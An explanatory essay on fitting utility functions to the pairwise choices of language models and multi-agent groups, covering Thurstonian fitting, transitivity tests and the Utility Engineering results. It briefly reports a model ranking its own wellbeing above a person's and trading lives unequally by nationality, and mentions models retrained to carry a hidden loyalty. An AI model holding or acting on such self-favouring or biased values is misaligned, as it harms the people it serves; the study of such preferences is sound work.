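# Fitting utility functions to the choices of language models and of groups of AI agents

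## Preferences, utility functions and what counts as a group's choice

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people choose, and researchers have begun to fit them to language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes, described in short texts such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They then searched for the numbers that best reproduced the answers. They read a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences, and they reported good fits for the larger models of the time.

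Many AI systems now combine several models. The models may vote, argue until they agree, or work under another model that assigns tasks and writes up the result. Such a group can answer the same questions as a single model, and fitting a utility function requires only the answers, so a researcher could fit one to the group as well as to one of its members. If a good fit is evidence that a single model has coherent preferences, could a good fit also show that a group is one agent?

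### Preferences

A preference is an agent's comparison between alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) allows the agent to be an individual or a collective. Formal work usually starts from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y if it ranks x at least as high as y. It strictly prefers x to y if it weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other.

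An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it also ranks x at least as high as z. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that meet both conditions coherent.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to one outcome should make an indifferent agent prefer it, but an agent who cannot compare the two may still have no preference. Sometimes more thought would settle the comparison, and sometimes nothing would, as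 when a person cannot rank the death of one friend against the death of two acquaintances.

When transitivity fails, the usual sign is a cycle, in which A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. A cycle is not necessarily a mistake, because there can be a sensible reason for each choice. A buyer might choose car A over car B for its speed, B over C for its safety, and C over A for its looks.

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Critics dispute the assumption that she will keep paying however often she has already traded.

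### When a utility function exists

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and therefore Cardiff to Amsterdam. A utility function can represent these preferences by assigning 3 to Cardiff, 2 to Bangkok and 1 to Amsterdam, but 300, 2 and 1 would do equally well. Such a utility function is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. For a finite set of outcomes, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

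If one answer changes, so that the traveller prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, then Amsterdam's number must be higher than Cardiff's, Cardiff's higher than Bangkok's, and Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's. Amsterdam's number would have to be higher than itself, so no utility function fits all three answers. A researcher could still pick numbers that match two of them. Fitting a utility function does this with many comparisons and tolerates some error. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next, so an occasional inconsistent answer does not prevent a fit.

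Arithmetic on ordinal utilities is not meaningful, because they represent only the order of outcomes. If one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second pair the higher average.

Averaging utilities is only meaningful if the function is cardinal, meaning that the distances between the numbers carry information as well as their order. The classic way to measure these distances is with lotteries. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as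 they are for temperature, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work just as well.

Even cardinal utilities cannot be compared between agents. Two travellers may give identical answers about the three cities and every lottery over them, although one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Anyone who wants to add up the utilities of a group's members therefore has to assume a common scale, because the members' choices do not determine one.

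### Ways of asking

A stated preference is what a respondent reports that it would choose, while a revealed preference is inferred from what it chooses when it faces the consequences. The two often differ in people. Mazeika and colleagues worked mainly with stated preferences, so the models did not receive what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made each model pick one of two tasks and then start work on it, so a model that picked the longer of two sorting jobs had to do it.

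Some researchers use "revealed" more loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han, contrasts the principles that a model endorses in the abstract with its decisions in concrete scenarios, and counts the decisions as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that a runaway trolley in a prompt is still hypothetical. The stricter usage seems better, but it limits research to choices that an experimenter can carry out. It would exclude, for example, an outcome that Mazeika and colleagues used, in which AIs gain the legal right to own property, because no laboratory can grant that right.

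The permitted answers matter too. Mazeika and colleagues used a forced choice between two outcomes, telling the model to reply with only "A" or "B" and offering no neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared forced choice with a format that adds the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They object that forced choice reduces strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty to a single A-or-B answer.

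Asking the same question repeatedly recovers some of the information the format loses. The choice probability is the share of trials in which the respondent picks one outcome over the other. A share near one suggests a firm preference. A share near one half is harder to interpret, because the model may be indifferent, have no view, or tend to answer "A" whatever the outcomes are. Mazeika and colleagues swap the order of the two options and pool the answers, so a model that always replies "A" gets an even split.

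Forced choice also guarantees completeness if a preference is just a disposition to choose, because a respondent that must always choose then has a preference about every pair. As a proxy for completeness, Mazeika and colleagues use how decisive a model is and whether its answers stay the same when they ask the question differently. Forced choice does not guarantee transitivity, since a respondent can follow every instruction and still produce cycles.

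### What to record as the group's choice

A single model's choice is usually clear because the model prints a letter. A group produces many outputs before it reaches an answer, so the researcher has to decide which of them counts as the group's choice. A collective is a set of agents, called members, whose outputs combine into one choice. The decision rule is the procedure that combines them. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that most systems rely on a majority vote, a judge or consensus. Developers usually test these rules on problems that have a correct answer. A question about which outcome is preferable has no correct answer, so accuracy cannot show which rule to use.

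**Voting.** Each member answers separately, and the researcher records the outcome with the most votes. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes ballots in which members rank the options, approve as many as they like, or spread a fixed number of points over them. With only two outcomes, ranking gives the same result as a simple vote, but points can give a different one because a member that splits its ten points six to four has less influence than one that puts all ten on one outcome.

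A collective's choice probability can differ from the split of its members' votes. If three of five members always vote for x and the other two always vote for y, x gets 60 per cent of the votes. But the collective chooses x every time, so its probability of choosing x is one.

In a **debate**, members see one another's answers and may revise their own. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a version in which an odd number of agents first answer independently. If more than half give the same answer, the process stops. Otherwise, each agent receives the competing answers and the reasoning behind them, then either proposes a new answer or sides with a peer. Further rounds follow, up to a limit. The researcher records the final agreed answer and ignores the initial ones.

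Studies differ on what counts as agreement. *ARLArena* requires only a bare majority, whereas Tillmann reserves the word "consensus" for cases in which nobody disagrees. Members may also never agree. Almost all the systems in Tillmann's review stop after a fixed number of rounds, and some then use a majority vote or a judge, an agent with the power to decide. An experimenter who adds such a fallback is studying two decision rules under one name. Discarding the deadlocked questions is probably worse, because it leaves gaps in the data, most likely at the pairs that divide the members most, and the remaining choices may make the group look more orderly than it is.

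**Orchestration.** An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and issues the final answer. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), the lead agent writes a plan with one subtask for each worker, reads what the workers find, sends them short messages between rounds, decides when the evidence is sufficient and writes the answer. It has no tools for acting on the environment. In the centralised version, the workers receive messages only from the lead agent, while in a hybrid version they also see one another's findings. Commercial products use the same pattern. In Anthropic's Claude Research agent, a lead agent plans the search and launches sub-agents that look for information in parallel (The Decoder, *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*).

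For an orchestrated system, the researcher records the orchestrator's output as the group's choice. But the orchestrator may ignore what the workers report, and if it does, a utility function fitted to those choices describes only one model.

The same five models could give different answers to the same question under the three arrangements. Suppose three of them start out favouring x and the other two favour y. A vote yields x. A debate that runs until everyone agrees might yield y if the minority argues well, and an orchestrator might side with either camp. So the group's utility function, if one exists, depends on the decision rule as well as on the five models.

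### Fit, mechanism and agency

Researchers and their readers often confuse three claims about a system. The claim of fit is that some utility function predicts the system's choices well. The claim of mechanism is that something in the system works as a utility function, in that it assigns values to outcomes and those values produce the choices. The claim of unified agency is that the system is one agent with its own goals, not just several agents whose outputs someone has combined.

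A utility function can fit a system's choices even if the system has no goals or doesn't assign values to outcomes. For example, a program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet makes choices with no cycles, and a utility function fits them perfectly. The program also has a mechanism, since it ranks descriptions by spelling and that ranking determines every choice, but hardly anyone would say it has goals. If a table of its answers for every pair replaced the program, the choices and the fit would stay the same, but nothing in the table would assign a value to any outcome.

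Mazeika and colleagues argue separately for fit, using the models' answers, and for mechanism, using what they call internal utility representations. How much the two claims differ depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind. On that view, an agent has preferences if a utility function fits its choices. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead think a preference is a judgement that explains the choice, so a good fit is only evidence of a preference. Wang and colleagues treat preferences as dispositions to choose, partly because this lets them leave aside whether models are conscious.

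A collective also raises the question of where a mechanism would be. It might be entirely in the orchestrator, or each member might have its own, with a decision rule that only counts their votes.

Unified agency is the hardest of the three to define. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) ascribe a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict what the group does. Their example is a termite colony. No single termite seems to aim to build a mound, but assuming that the colony does predicts its behaviour well. When they wrote, they knew of no case of such collective agency among advanced AI agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) also take this behavioural view in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, and contrast it with richer philosophical accounts, including Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents. Some of these accounts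 require members to take their collaborators' mental states into account. A utility function that fits a group's choices well is therefore fairly strong evidence of agency on the behavioural view, but much weaker evidence on the richer accounts, because a record of choices doesn't show how the members regard one another.

Even the behavioural view needs a further condition, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number is compatible with any behaviour, and admitting it would make everything an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of deciding differs between at least two settings of its surroundings. They add that agency may involve more than rational, goal-driven behaviour. Checking fitted utilities against choices left out of the fitting rules out the constant function, which doesn't predict any particular choice. But a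 researcher who always puts the same questions to the same group in the same conditions has not yet tested whether the group would decide differently if its surroundings changed.

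## How the Thurstonian model is fitted and checked

A Thurstonian model gives each outcome a mean, which serves as its utility, and a variance, which describes how much that utility changes from one choice to the next.

### Collecting the choices

The researcher first writes the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short texts, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They presented the model with two texts at a time, as observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state it would prefer. The rest of the world stays unspecified, so, as they acknowledge, a model that already believes cancer has been cured may give a low utility to "cancer has been cured" because the text changes nothing for it. Utilities from two respondents with different background beliefs are therefore not strictly comparable.

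Next, the researcher asks about each chosen pair ten times in each order. The share of the 20 answers that favour an outcome is its observed choice probability. Mazeika and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, to 1.0. At a temperature of zero, a model would almost always repeat its most likely answer, so asking again would add nothing. Twenty answers still give a coarse measurement, because the share can only change in steps of 0.05 and its standard error is about 0.11 when the true probability is one half. In preliminary trials, however, asking more times barely changed the fitted utilities.

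Pooling the two orders treats a model that answers "A" in both as indifferent between the options. Mazeika and colleagues defend this with an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $3,000, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, as it would if it were indifferent at about $3,000.

Asking about every pair is feasible only for small sets. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, with ten askings each. But 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and 20 askings of each would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7 per cent, and let the early answers guide the choice of later pairs:

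1. They draw a random set of pairs in which each outcome appears twice, collect the answers and fit the model.
2. They look for new pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. By default, a pair must be in the lowest 10 per cent on closeness of means and the lowest 20 per cent on earlier comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, they relax both limits.
3. They ask about up to 500 of these pairs, refit the model and return to the previous step.

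Adaptive selection avoids lopsided comparisons because they are uninformative. Nearly any respondent will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, so the answer barely helps to place either among the other 498 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues report that adaptive selection gave higher accuracy than random selection for the same number of questions.

The test pairs need to be chosen separately, because adaptive selection fills the fitting data with pairs whose options are almost equally preferred. Mazeika and colleagues test the fit on randomly drawn pairs not used in the fitting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which replicated the procedure, set aside 5 per cent of all pairs for testing at the start and chose pairs adaptively only from the rest.

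### Fitting the means and variances

In a Thurstonian model, every choice involves two fresh draws. The utility of outcome x comes from a normal distribution with mean μx and standard deviation σx (the square root of the variance), the utility of y comes from its own distribution, and the respondent picks the outcome with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that this difference is positive is

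P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each has a variance of 1/2. The variances of any two outcomes add up to 1, so the denominator is 1. The respondent chooses A over B with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and B over C with the same probability. It chooses A over C with probability Φ(1), or 0.84.

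Fitting runs this calculation backwards. A computer starts with arbitrary means and variances, predicts a probability for each pair in the data, and adjusts the numbers to bring the predictions closer to the observed shares. The usual measure of the remaining gap is the negative log-likelihood. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, use a version that adds up, over all pairs,

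−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where p is the observed share and q the predicted probability. For a pair with an observed share of 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.50. A prediction of 0.6 gives 0.59 and a prediction of 0.99 gives 0.93, so overconfidence is expensive.

The data don't determine the origin or the unit of the utility scale. The origin is arbitrary because adding 10 to every mean leaves the differences between means unchanged. The unit is arbitrary because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the ratios of those differences to the standard deviations unchanged. Makur and Singh fix the origin by making the utilities sum to zero. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed using the standard deviation of one item as the unit.

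The cardinal utilities that economists derive from lotteries also have an arbitrary origin and unit, but the distances in a Thurstonian model come from inconsistent choices. Two outcomes are close together if the respondent's choices between them vary and far apart if they seldom do. If a respondent chooses A over B, B over C and A over C on all 20 occasions, the loss keeps falling as the means move apart, and the data determine only the order of the outcomes. Makur and Singh exclude this case by assuming that no choice probability comes too near 0 or 1. With real respondents, the pairs that receive mixed answers keep the means from moving apart indefinitely.

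### Thurstone's law and the Bradley-Terry model

Thurstone published the underlying equation in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. It applies to a single observer who compares each pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal", as with a language model under forced choice. Thurstone soon applied it beyond perception, and one of the papers in *The Measurement of Value* uses it to scale the seriousness of criminal offences.

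The law has five cases, which differ in how much they simplify. The complete equation allows the two draws to be correlated, but Mazeika and colleagues assume they are independent. This assumption can fail. For example, the appeal of receiving $10,000 may vary a good deal from one choice to the next, and so may the appeal of $10,001, but the two should rise and fall together, so a sensible respondent will take the larger sum nearly every time. With independent draws, the model predicts a nearly even split between any two outcomes with large variances and almost equal means.

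Case III of Thurstone's law of comparative judgment lets each item have its own standard deviation, as Mazeika and colleagues do, while Case V gives all items the same one. Thurstone compared the two cases in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* and described a criterion for choosing between them.

The Bradley-Terry model is the common alternative. It gives each outcome a single score s and no variance:

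P(x over y) = e^(sx) / (e^(sx) + e^(sy))

This is the same as passing the difference sx − sy through the logistic curve, whereas Thurstone used the cumulative normal curve. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives both formulas and notes that researchers can fit either by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the loss above.

Replacing the logistic curve with a normal one makes little difference to the predictions. If a respondent chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.69, as in the example, Bradley-Terry predicts 0.83 for A over C and the equal-variance Thurstonian model predicts 0.84. Telling the two models apart on that pair would require asking the question about ten thousand times. Letting the variances differ between options matters much more, because the model can then produce patterns of choice that no Bradley-Terry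 model can.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity applies to settled preferences, and there are several versions of it for choice probabilities. Suppose a respondent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B, and at least as often as it chooses B over C. The example above meets both requirements, since 0.84 is more than 0.69.

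Every Thurstonian model with independent draws satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. The respondent chooses A over B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher mean, and means are numbers, so these preferences cannot form a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity holds in the Thurstonian model when all the variances are equal, and it always holds in the Bradley-Terry model. In both cases, each choice probability depends only on the difference between two utilities, and the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

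Unequal variances can break the strong form. Let the means be 2, 1 and 0, and the standard deviations 3, 0.5 and 0.5:

- For A over B, the difference in means is 1 and the denominator is √9.25, or 3.04, so the probability is Φ(0.33) = 0.63.
- For B over C, the difference is again 1 but the denominator is only √0.5, or 0.71, so the probability is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.
- For A over C, the difference is 2 and the denominator is 3.04, so the probability is Φ(0.66) = 0.74.

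The strong form would require at least 0.92 for A over C. The means are still in the order A, B, C, and the respondent favours the outcome with the higher mean in every pair. The probability for A over C falls short because A's utility varies so much that it is often below C's. Thurstone described the same effect in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* and concluded that equal differences are equally often noticed only if the items vary equally.

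Even with unequal variances, if the draws are independent, the respondent must choose A over C at least as often as it chooses the favored option in the less lopsided of the other two pairs. This condition is called moderate stochastic transitivity. Here the probability of choosing A over C is 0.74, above the required minimum of 0.63. The condition holds because the denominator behaves like a distance, so its value for A and C never exceeds the sum of its values for the other two pairs.

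Human choices sometimes violate the strong form by a wide margin. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose between 17 snacks, seeing each pair once. Given the shares of choices that favoured KitKat over M&M's and M&M's over fruit snacks, the strong form requires a share of at least 0.839 for KitKat over fruit snacks, but the observed share was 0.613. These shares pool choices from different people, so either disagreement between people or unequal variances could explain the shortfall.

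Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure how far choices depart from the strong form. They rank the items by average share of wins, take triples in that order, and average the amount by which the probability for the outer pair falls short of what the strong form requires. In the unequal-variance example the shortfall is 0.18. The strong form holds for the models the paper defines, in which the noise has the same distribution for every item, but it can fail when each outcome has its own variance. A shortfall too large to be sampling error is therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry and Case V, but a single ordering with unequal variances could also produce it. The paper's statement that all random utility models, including that of Mazeika and colleagues, satisfy the strong form is too broad.

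### What the usual checks measure

**Held-out accuracy** is the share of test pairs in which the respondent more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean. A respondent that answers at random has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, and Mazeika and colleagues obtained 50.3 per cent when they simulated one.

High accuracy is easier to reach than it seems, because most random pairs are far apart in the ranking. Among 500 ranked outcomes, only 19 per cent of pairs are within 50 places of each other. A fitted ranking that ordered every pair further apart than that correctly, and did no better than chance on the rest, would be about 90 per cent accurate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* treats a held-out accuracy of 0.85 only as a sanity check, and also tests whether the utility of saving members of a group rises with the number saved, as it should.

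**Decisiveness** is how far the choices are from an even split. Mazeika and colleagues measure it as average confidence, the share of answers that go to the favoured outcome, averaged over pairs. With 20 answers per pair, random choices would give an average confidence of 58.8 per cent, because 20 coin tosses rarely split ten and ten. Their simulation gave 58.7 per cent. The chance level would be 62.3 per cent with ten answers per pair and 100 per cent with one, so confidence scores from studies with different numbers of answers per pair are not comparable.

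A respondent can also be decisive without being coherent. One that tossed a coin once for each pair and always repeated the result would have an average confidence of 100 per cent, although its answers would follow no order. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using the fitted probability P for each pair instead of the raw share. Its measure is the average of |2P − 1|, which is 0 if every pair is even and 1 if every choice is certain. The coin-toss respondent would score low, because each outcome would win about half its comparisons, so the fitted means would be close together.

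**The share of cyclic triples** measures intransitivity directly. Three outcomes form three pairs, which a respondent can answer in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. A respondent that answers every pair at random therefore produces cycles in 25 per cent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues report the logarithm of the cycle probability for their random respondent as −0.484, without giving the base. The probability would be 33 per cent in base ten or 62 per cent with natural logarithms. Both are above 25 per cent, so the researchers may have handled ties or sampled triples in a way that changes the baseline.

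A respondent can have an ordering and still give answers that form cycles. The respondent in the first example, with probabilities of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.84, fits the model exactly, but if it were asked about each pair once, its answers would form a cycle 16 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of 20 answers per pair would reduce this to well below 1 per cent. Position bias also affects cycle counts, including those in *AI Revealed Preferences*, which come from observed choices. If a respondent always picks the first option and is asked about each pair once, with the options in random order, its answers form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, the same rate as choosing by coin flip. Counting cycles in the fitted ranking would be pointless, since a ranking cannot contain any.

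### Why accuracy is weaker than a goodness-of-fit test

To compute accuracy, a researcher records only whether each choice probability is above or below one half, so shares of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same answer. The table adds a third respondent to the two worked examples.

| Respondent | A over B | B over C | A over C | Strong form holds | Some independent Thurstonian model fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
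| Equal variances | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal variances | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| Third respondent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | No | No |

The third respondent violates even the moderate form, so no choice of means and variances can reproduce its probabilities. But the ranking A, B, C predicts the favoured outcome in every pair for all three respondents, so accuracy is 100 per cent even for the third.

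A goodness-of-fit test compares the probabilities themselves. Makur and Singh developed one for generalised Thurstone models, in which each item has one utility and the noise has the same known distribution for every item. Bradley-Terry and Case V both belong to this family. The test splits the answers for each pair into two halves and fits the utilities to the first half. It then uses the second half to estimate the squared gap between the true probability and the fitted one, q. If x wins Z of the k comparisons in that half, the pair contributes

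Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) − 2qZ/k + q²

For a given q, this estimate equals the squared gap on average. Squaring the difference between the observed share and q would overestimate it, because the share also fluctuates by chance. The test statistic is the sum of these estimates over all pairs.

Makur and Singh set the threshold above which the statistic counts as too large by simulating data from many models that belong to the family, computing the statistic for each, and taking the 95th percentile. They applied the test to a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers. For small sets of the most frequently compared chatbots, the statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10 per cent of random splits of the data. This rose to about 60 per cent for the top 21, which suggests that a single scale describes a few chatbots well but fits a larger group badly.

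With enough data, such a test will reject a model whose errors are too small to matter, so a researcher should report the size of the gap as well as the test's result. When the data cover every pair, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), for n items and k comparisons per pair, so quadrupling k halves it. Makur and Singh's guarantees also don't cover a model with a separate variance for each outcome. A researcher could split the data and simulate a threshold for that model in the same way, but would need to check how often the test gives the wrong result.

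Passing the test is also not evidence of strong preferences, because a respondent that tosses a coin for every answer fits a Thurstonian model perfectly, with all the means equal. Revelle demonstrates this in the documentation for a Thurstone scaling function in the statistics language R. Given 100 random orderings, the function returns a nearly perfect goodness of fit, because all the shares are near one half, the model predicts one half, and the residuals are tiny. This respondent's held-out accuracy would be near 50 per cent, which would reveal the problem. The third respondent in the table has perfect accuracy but would fail a goodness-of-fit test.

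## Pairwise-choice experiments on single language models

Mazeika and colleagues studied 23 language models, 18 with open weights and 5 proprietary. Their appendix lists 28 open models, however, so it is unclear exactly which models each graph includes. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest open one had 405 billion. The newest models date from late 2024 and are now old. Every model answered the same forced-choice question about pairs drawn from the same 500 outcomes.

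### Coherence and benchmark scores

More capable models were easier to fit. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's held-out choices with 92.0 per cent accuracy, and its average confidence was 90.3 per cent, both far above the scores of the simulated random respondent. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1 per cent for the largest models. GPT-4o's rate seems to have been higher, at about 2.5 per cent (the logarithm of its cycle probability was −1.61, and their graph uses base ten), compared with 33 per cent for the random respondent.

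"Scale" in these results means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and not its number of parameters. Most of the claims about scale are correlations across models between that score and some other measure:

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities | 0.76 |
| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Logarithm of the cycle probability | −0.79 |
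| Error on lotteries with stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error on lotteries with unstated probabilities | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing means by their likely ends | −0.56 |
| Share of open-ended answers that name the top-utility option | 0.87 |
| Spread of utilities among models with similar scores | −0.98 |

These correlations don't show that capability causes coherence. Most of the models come from a few families, such as Llama and Qwen, whose members share training data and methods, so the 23 models amount to fewer than 23 independent observations. A utility function might also fit a weak model's choices badly because the model has no settled ranking, doesn't understand what a national carbon tax is, or answers "A" by default.

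Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models that researchers had deliberately retrained to have some fault or unusual character, such as a hidden loyalty. Most still did well on MMLU, but almost all were much less decisive than the models they came from. So a model can have the knowledge needed for MMLU without having decisive preferences. Among ordinary models, Arcadia Alignment found that decisiveness rose with capability within each family and tended to rise across families, though not consistently among the most capable models.

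*AI Wellbeing*, a larger study by Ren and colleagues, found a similar trend after fitting utilities to models' comparisons of conversations, images and audio clips. The more capable of the 56 models gave more coherent orderings, according to a review of the study, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). The comparisons correlated only moderately with the models' direct reports about themselves (0.47 on average across 42 models).

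### Lotteries and open-ended questions

A utility function that fits a model's choices between guaranteed outcomes may not describe how it chooses under risk. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the options and fitted a utility to each lottery. They compared each fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. If $0 has a utility of −1 and $100 has a utility of 1, an expected-utility maximiser should give this lottery a utility of 0, so a fitted value of 0.4 would be an error of 0.4. The average error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores.

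This is a demanding test, because the distances between Thurstonian utilities come from inconsistent choices and not from attitudes to risk. A model could maximise expected utility perfectly and still show a large error if its inconsistency had an unrelated source, such as confusing wording. A small error is some evidence that the fitted distances are meaningful, but it is weaker evidence when a lottery's two prizes are close in utility, because any respondent that ranks the lottery between them will then have a small error.

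In other lotteries the model had to infer the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error again fell as MMLU scores rose, though the correlation was weaker.

A related test measured whether models value actions for their likely results. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves. If a model values hard work only as a means, the utility it assigns to hard work should be 0.7 times the utility of promotion plus 0.3 times that of burning out. More capable models came closer to this pattern. When Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the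 errors were much larger and no longer fell as MMLU scores rose.

They also asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The strength of this result depends on the number of options, since guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time with four and 2 per cent with fifty. The result shows that the rankings carry over from "A" or "B" answers to free text, but these are still stated preferences because the models only said what they would choose.

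### Reading utilities from activations

The results so far concern how well utility functions fit a model's choices. To look for evidence of the mechanism behind those choices, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The model read one outcome at a time, and the probe estimated that outcome's mean and variance. The researchers then checked how well these estimates predicted the model's choices.

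The probe did little better than chance on Llama 3.2 1B, but on Llama 3.3 70B it was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The published comparisons cover only a handful of models, so this trend with model size is based on less data than the correlations in the table.

Because the model read each outcome alone, its activations contained information about the outcome's rank before any comparison. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose. The activations may also encode how pleasant the text sounds or how many people the outcome affects, and a probe could predict many choices from those features. Stronger evidence would come from changing the activations and seeing whether the choices change as predicted.

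### Exchange rates and retraining

Fitted utilities can also show how much of one good a model would give up for another. For outcomes of the form "N units of X", Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and looked for amounts of two goods with equal utility. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

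The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small errors. If a is 0.5 for both goods, a utility gap of 1.15 corresponds to a tenfold difference in the number of lives. The ranking of two countries may therefore be more reliable than the exchange rate between them.

In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a group. For each question, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded their votes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the vote split. Its agreement with the majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

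So a single model can learn to imitate a group's votes fairly well. But the citizens were assigned separately for each question, so the assembly was not a fixed group. The 90.6 per cent figure measures the model's agreement with the majority, not how well a utility function fits the votes.

### Later studies of single models

*How AI Systems Think About Education* applied the method to GPT-5.1 in December 2025. It used 144 scenarios, three for each of 48 teaching principles developed with a panel of experts. One scenario followed the principle, one was neutral and one contradicted it. The study reported that 99.78 per cent of sampled triples were free of cycles and that the fitted utilities matched 92.79 per cent of the model's choices.

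This design makes a good fit easier to obtain. The two scenarios differ in type in 67 per cent of the 10,296 pairs, so a model would order all of those pairs consistently if it always ranked scenarios that follow a principle first, neutral ones second and contradictory ones last. The accuracy also seems to have been measured on the same pairs used for the fit, but with 288 parameters and over 10,000 pairs, that probably makes little difference.

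*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utility functions to the choices of seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. One of the four outcome sets consisted of policies, and the other three described numbers of lives saved, sorted by religion, nationality or animal species. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome set, held-out accuracy averaged 94.4 per cent and never fell below 88.9 per cent.

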